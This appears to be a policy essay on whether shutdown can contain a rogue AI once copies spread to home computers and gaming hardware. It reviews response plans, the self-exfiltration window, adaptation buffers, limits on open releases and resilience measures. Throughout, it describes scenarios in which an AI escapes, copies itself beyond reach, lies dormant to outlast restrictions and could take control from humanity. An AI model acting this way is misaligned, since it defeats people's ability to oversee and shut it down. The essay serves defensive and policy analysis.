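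Samsung did far better in 2016 after some of its Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire. It offered refunds or replacements, airlines banned the phone, and an update stopped phones in the United States from charging. By January 2017 Samsung had recovered about 96% of the roughly 3 million it had sold. Owners still hadn't returned around 120,000 phones, even though they could get a refund and keeping the phone risked a house fire.

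## Relying on containment after deployment

Samsung had made and sold the phones it was recalling and could update them remotely, yet it still didn't get all of them back. Anyone trying to remove a rogue AI from ordinary computers would have none of these advantages. The argument against relying on shutdown starts from that difficulty and has three steps:

1. To shut an AI down, people must be able to find and reach the hardware it runs on.
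2. Capable models increasingly run on hardware that people can't find or can't reach.
3. Once such a model is loose, shutdown therefore can't be the main safeguard.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if AI systems exist only in data centres. If a system has spread widely across personal computers, they think it is unclear whether shutdown is technically feasible at all. They list blackouts, electromagnetic pulses and "pervasive cyber weapons" only as subjects for further research. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development early, so they have a reason to stress how little anyone could do later.

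Vermeer reached a similar view in a different way, by examining his three worldwide options. He concluded that existing tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and that people must therefore make sure they never face one. This conclusion doesn't cover local measures, which he left out. He also didn't compare ways of preventing the crisis, so his paper can't show which would work.

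### Where the argument holds

Containing an AI doesn't always require finding the computers it runs on. A blackout can shut down computers at unknown addresses, and an antivirus update can delete a file from millions of machines without anyone visiting them. But blackouts end and owners can refuse updates, so some copies would survive both. Eradicating the AI would therefore require finding the hardware that holds those copies.

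Whether partial containment is enough depends on the kind of harm. If an AI is running online frauds, stopping 90% of its copies might prevent roughly 90% of the losses. But if it is about to publish the design of a weapon, stopping 90% of them doesn't prevent the harm, because any remaining copy can publish it.

It also matters what counts as a capable model. The best models still need data centres, but not all policies are aimed at them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner separates policies aimed at this frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government worried about the most advanced system can watch a few large sites, while one worried about any model able to help a novice attack a power grid has to watch more machines every year, because that ability takes less and less computing power. Toner compares this to a nuclear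 bomb that needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The argument also holds only if a model small enough for such hardware can do catastrophic harm, an assumption missing from its three steps.

### Could a small model cause a catastrophe?

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence that a model can do one step toward a catastrophe doesn't show that it can do the others. To cause a catastrophe by itself, a small model would have to break into computers, keep running there, do damage that spreads far beyond them, and outlast people's attempts to stop it. There is some evidence that small models can do part of the first step, but very little that they can do the rest.

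Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, a newsletter article, describes a test by the security company AISLE. AISLE showed eight other models a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Claude Mythos Preview had found. All eight recognised it, including one that uses only 3.6B parameters per token. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the eight models only had to recognise a flaw that Mythos Preview had to find. AISLE also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

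Many cheap attempts can partly make up for a model's lack of skill. On AISI's simulated company network, a full-length attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. However, more attempts don't help a model that gets stuck at the same point every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro is a large model, and someone running a small one at home would pay only for electricity.

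Large computing resources still give defenders a big advantage. A rogue AI running on 10,000 gaming computers would draw about 5 megawatts, a sixtieth of the power used by a 300-megawatt data centre. Defenders with that data centre could run many more copies, use larger models and let them work longer on each problem. But they have to protect every important system, because the AI may need to get into only one.

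Causing some of the worst harms also takes more than a computer. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. A model on a phone can give advice but can't supply any of these. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders without knowing whether the customer used an AI or where it ran.

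A small model could do wide damage without escaping if many organisations depended on it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that even limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at large scale or connect them to important decisions. If 1,000 waterworks used the same model to control their pumps, one flaw could make them all fail at once. Shutdown would work well here because the operators know where their copies are, provided staff can still run the pumps by hand.

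A model that fits on a gaming graphics card today almost certainly couldn't cause a global catastrophe by itself. Even the much larger models in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face broke into only one company, which is serious but far from a global catastrophe. The argument against relying on shutdown is therefore more convincing for later models than for current ones. It gives governments a reason to have other safeguards in place before a dangerous ability reaches small hardware, which could happen about two years after the ability first appears.

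### What a response plan assumes

In his response plan, Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The plan can help only in the costly cases. For the others, he recommends preparing beforehand so that recovery becomes costly instead of impossible. For example, if people can shut down a power station by hand, an AI that takes over the station's software can't remove that option.

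His measures target five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them could be enough for it to survive in one area. Small hardware lowers the requirements for survival further. A laptop with a solar panel can run a small model without a data centre, a network, a robot or the grid, and would need a factory only when a part broke.

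He sorts the measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. The last column of the table applies them to a small model on a home computer.

| Class | When to use it | Measures against an AI that resists | Effect on a copy at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The damage doesn't justify restricting critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating systems, at most shutting down one data centre | None, unless investigators know which computer it is on |
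| 1 | The damage justifies some restrictions | Shutting down computing clusters, cutting networks, disabling robots | Loses its connection but keeps running |
| 2 | The AI is about to take control from humanity | Shutting down power and production widely | Stops unless it has its own power, and the file survives |

Gruetzemacher recognises the problem in the middle row. Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities control, and he warns that a sophisticated AI may have moved to consumer devices. The authorities would then have to choose between a measure that misses many copies and one that could harm billions of people.

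He suggests using a class of measures once the AI's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This rule needs adjusting for small hardware, where the measures do just as much damage but are less likely to work. Suppose an AI threatens 10,000 lives and a blackout would kill 1,000 people. If the blackout were certain to stop the AI, it would save a net 9,000 lives. If it had only a 5% chance, it would save 500 on average and still kill 1,000.

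He also distinguishes an AI that resists from an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly. A stock exchange can enforce such a rule because all trades go through its own computers, but no one has similar control over AI models on home computers.

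#### The time before an AI has spread

Shutdown is most likely to succeed soon after a highly capable AI escapes, while it is operating independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window.

There is less time to stop a small model from being copied. If OpenAI met its one-hour target for pausing suspicious activity, it could interrupt the copying of a 1-terabyte model over a gigabit connection, but a 5-gigabyte model would already have been copied. A large model also needs a suitable server to run on, and there are far fewer of those to search than there are gaming computers that could run a small model.

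#### Why containment isn't enough

As Gruetzemacher warned, surviving copies can start again once power and networks return. Responders could reduce this risk by restoring services in stages. For example, they could keep networks disconnected while power comes back, and run data centres in a restricted mode until staff have checked them.

A company can check every computer in its own data centre before reconnecting it, but nobody could do that for every home computer. Gruetzemacher also expects a contained AI to stay quiet, which would tempt people to end the restrictions early. A month without any sign of the AI could mean that no copies are left or that the remaining ones are inactive.

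### Agreeing on a response

Gruetzemacher's plan doesn't cover how to detect a rogue AI or how governments would cooperate. Both problems came up in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players had to advise the president before anyone knew who was responsible.

Smith and colleagues report that the players' options conflicted most clearly over China. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Small models would make it even harder to identify the attacker, since a state, a criminal and a rogue AI could be running the same downloaded file.

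The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones. They thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down particular robots or control systems and would need help from the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones.

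Players in all four exercises said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and Smith and colleagues list a private channel to Beijing among the things to set up in advance. The exercises are weak evidence about whether any of this would work, because RAND wrote the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario and 33 of the 50 players were analysts, not current or former officials. They are better evidence of what people in the players' position would find missing.

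Vermeer also concludes that planning before a crisis could make a large difference. If governments had already agreed on what to do, each could shut down data centres and networks in its own territory. This would do less damage and be more likely to succeed than one country acting alone. An agreement would be most useful while the AI still depended on those sites.

### The time before an ability spreads

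Dangerous abilities don't appear everywhere at once, so people may have time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the delay. When developers learn to get more out of the same computing power, more of them can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

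Suppose an ability first costs $900 million to develop and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A developer with $100 million can afford it after two years, and one with $10 million after about four. By the end of the second year, $900 million buys what would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The largest developers are therefore the first to see a dangerous ability, and they have more capable systems by the time others reach it.

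Toner calls the time this gives defenders an adaptation buffer. Its length is:

*adaptation buffer = date when an ability is widely available − date when people can clearly foresee it*

People can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting abilities earlier. She suggests governments could use that time to stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help infrastructure companies improve their security.

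For cyberattacks, the buffer ends in two stages. In AISI's tests, open models matched closed ones after 4 to 7 months. Until then, the developer can still withdraw the model. Afterwards, anyone with a suitable server can run an open model with the same ability. Authorities can at least look for those servers until the ability fits on a gaming card, which might take another year and a half.

#### Are defenders using it?

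So far, defenders seem to be wasting part of the buffer. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reviews the months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. New models found security flaws faster and in greater numbers, but people didn't repair them any faster. If defenders find 1,000 flaws a month and fix 300, they have 4,200 unfixed flaws after six months, and an attacker who also finds one could exploit it.

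*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is also pessimistic. It identifies the main danger as defenders falling behind attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate their work and face fewer obstacles. It cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber abilities are doubling every four months. That pace could also favour defenders, since one with the best closed model would have about 2.6 times the cyber ability of an attacker whose open model is five and a half months behind. But the lead protects only the organisations that use the better model.

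Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic because defenders have handled similar changes before. For years, anyone has been able to download software that finds security flaws on a scale no human can match, and these programs became standard tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers took down major shopping sites and search engines.

The time available to prepare defences could also shrink. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's defences depend on the time between a company telling governments about a dangerous ability and irresponsible people getting it. If AI speeds up AI research, new abilities could arrive faster than institutions can adapt. A company that keeps an ability secret also leaves governments less time to prepare.

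Toner says that her argument is about people misusing AI and that she is much less confident about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Some of the preparation would still help, because an AI that spreads by breaking into computers needs security flaws just as criminals do, and fixing them leaves fewer computers it can break into. But defenders can learn from each criminal attack before the next one, and they might not get another chance after a sufficiently capable rogue AI's first attack.

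### Preventing the spread

Barnett and colleagues prefer to keep dangerous models from spreading. The table shows some of their measures and their ratings of how ready the technology is. "Medium" means that a measure would take significant effort to implement.

| Measure | Readiness | Effect on small hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from theft | Medium | Keeps closed models off other people's machines | Slower, more restricted work for developers |
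| Limit open release of high-risk models | High | Ends legal downloads of those models | Less private use and outside research |
| Ban some research on better algorithms | Medium | Slows the shrinking of models | Limits on what people may study and publish |
| Build models that run only on certain hardware | Low | Makes stolen weights much less useful | Customers depend on particular chips |
| Restrict consumer computing | Low | Leaves fewer machines able to run a model | Limits on what people can buy, perhaps monitoring |

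These ratings cover only technology, not political feasibility. A government could limit open release without new technology, but developers in other countries could still publish similar models. The research ban is also much more intrusive than its "medium" rating suggests. Barnett and colleagues list supporting measures such as monitoring AI researchers' computers and tracking where key researchers work, and perhaps their physical location.

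If algorithms keep improving, a dangerous model will need less hardware, which gives governments more reason to control home computers. Barnett and colleagues argue that limited oversight now could avoid more intrusive controls later, and they warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release "may not be possible at all". They acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand international authority over AI and delay some benefits, though they expect many narrower uses of AI to remain available.

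Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner responded that such a system would have to become more invasive each year while working less well, though she supports delaying wide release for a limited time.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare the proposals with the US government's attempt to control encryption software. The government restricted exports, proposed guaranteed access for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of AI controls to say in advance where they would stop. They also warn that if a country relies only on restricting access, one discovery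 that makes models cheaper to train could undo its protection.

The disagreement is mostly about how bad the first failure could be. Permanent controls on research and home computers are hard to justify if societies can recover from early attacks and learn from them. But if one escaped AI could permanently take control from humanity, there would be no chance to correct the mistake. Neither side can settle this with evidence from current models.

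### Why nobody can recall an open release

When a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI explains that publishing the weights permanently ends all of this. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

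A published model can also become more dangerous later, because people can train it further, give it better tools or let it work longer on each problem. Tests before release can't measure what a model will do with tools that don't exist yet. Toner worries that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The least cautious developer may decide for everyone whether the weights of capable models become public. Suppose ten companies have similar models and each has a 10% chance of publishing its weights this year. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish, and the others can't reverse that decision.

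Open models also have benefits that a ban would sacrifice. AISI notes that people can run them without sending data to the provider, adapt them to their own needs and rely on the model not changing. Researchers, including some at AISI, use them to study safety. Most of these benefits would survive a delay of some months for the few models with dangerous abilities. Waiting also leaves a company free to publish later, which matters because it can't take back a model it has published.

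### Safeguards that remain if shutdown fails

Staged access, pre-release testing and stronger critical systems all reduce the need for shutdown, but some protect more than others once copies of a model are out of reach.

| Safeguard | Before the model spreads | After shutdown has failed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Defenders use the model before the public | Repairs they have already made still work | Depends on secure weights and quick repairs |
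| Pre-release testing | Developer learns what to fix or withhold | Responders know some of the model's abilities | The model may escape before or during the test |
| Stronger critical systems | Fewer systems are open to attack | Essential services fail less often and recover faster | Slow, expensive and never complete |

#### Staged access

With staged access, a developer gives a model to selected users first, often security teams, and to others later. An article in Lawfare argues that this helps defenders fix the many software flaws that new models find before attackers have the same ability. Staged access also delays useful products and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model. If someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer decide who uses them. Finding flaws early then helps only if defenders have already fixed them.

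#### Testing before release

Testing helps stop a model only if the developer changes its plans when the results are bad. It is only modestly useful after an escape, though responders who know that a model is poor at breaking into well-maintained computers can concentrate on poorly maintained ones.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* noted in April 2025 that government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies were already using internally. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test, a stage these checks did not cover. A safety test of a dangerous model therefore needs its own containment, with monitoring and a practised way to stop it.

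#### Stronger critical systems

Hospitals, power companies and waterworks can protect themselves from an AI without anyone having to find or delete its copies. Suppose an AI attacks 1,000 hospitals, 200 of them have a flaw it can use, and each of those 200 loses its computers for two weeks. Together they lose 2,800 days of normal service. If repairs reduce the number with the flaw to 20 and good backups restore service in a day, the loss falls to 20 days.

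*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) compares such measures, which prepare for the effects of AI models, to building flood defences against climate change. Restricting what the models can do is like cutting emissions. The paper predicts that restrictions will become less feasible and less effective over time, so it recommends preparing for AI's effects as well as restricting it. Barnett and colleagues likewise suggest fail-safe mechanisms for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that one failure doesn't set off others.

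Preparation has limits too. Backups can't undo deaths during an attack, and an AI may find a weakness nobody thought to fix. Preparation also requires many organisations to act, while limiting releases requires only a government and a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour preparation, concede that the US government is bad at the funding and coordination it requires. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk, because many have weak defences and can't improve them without help.
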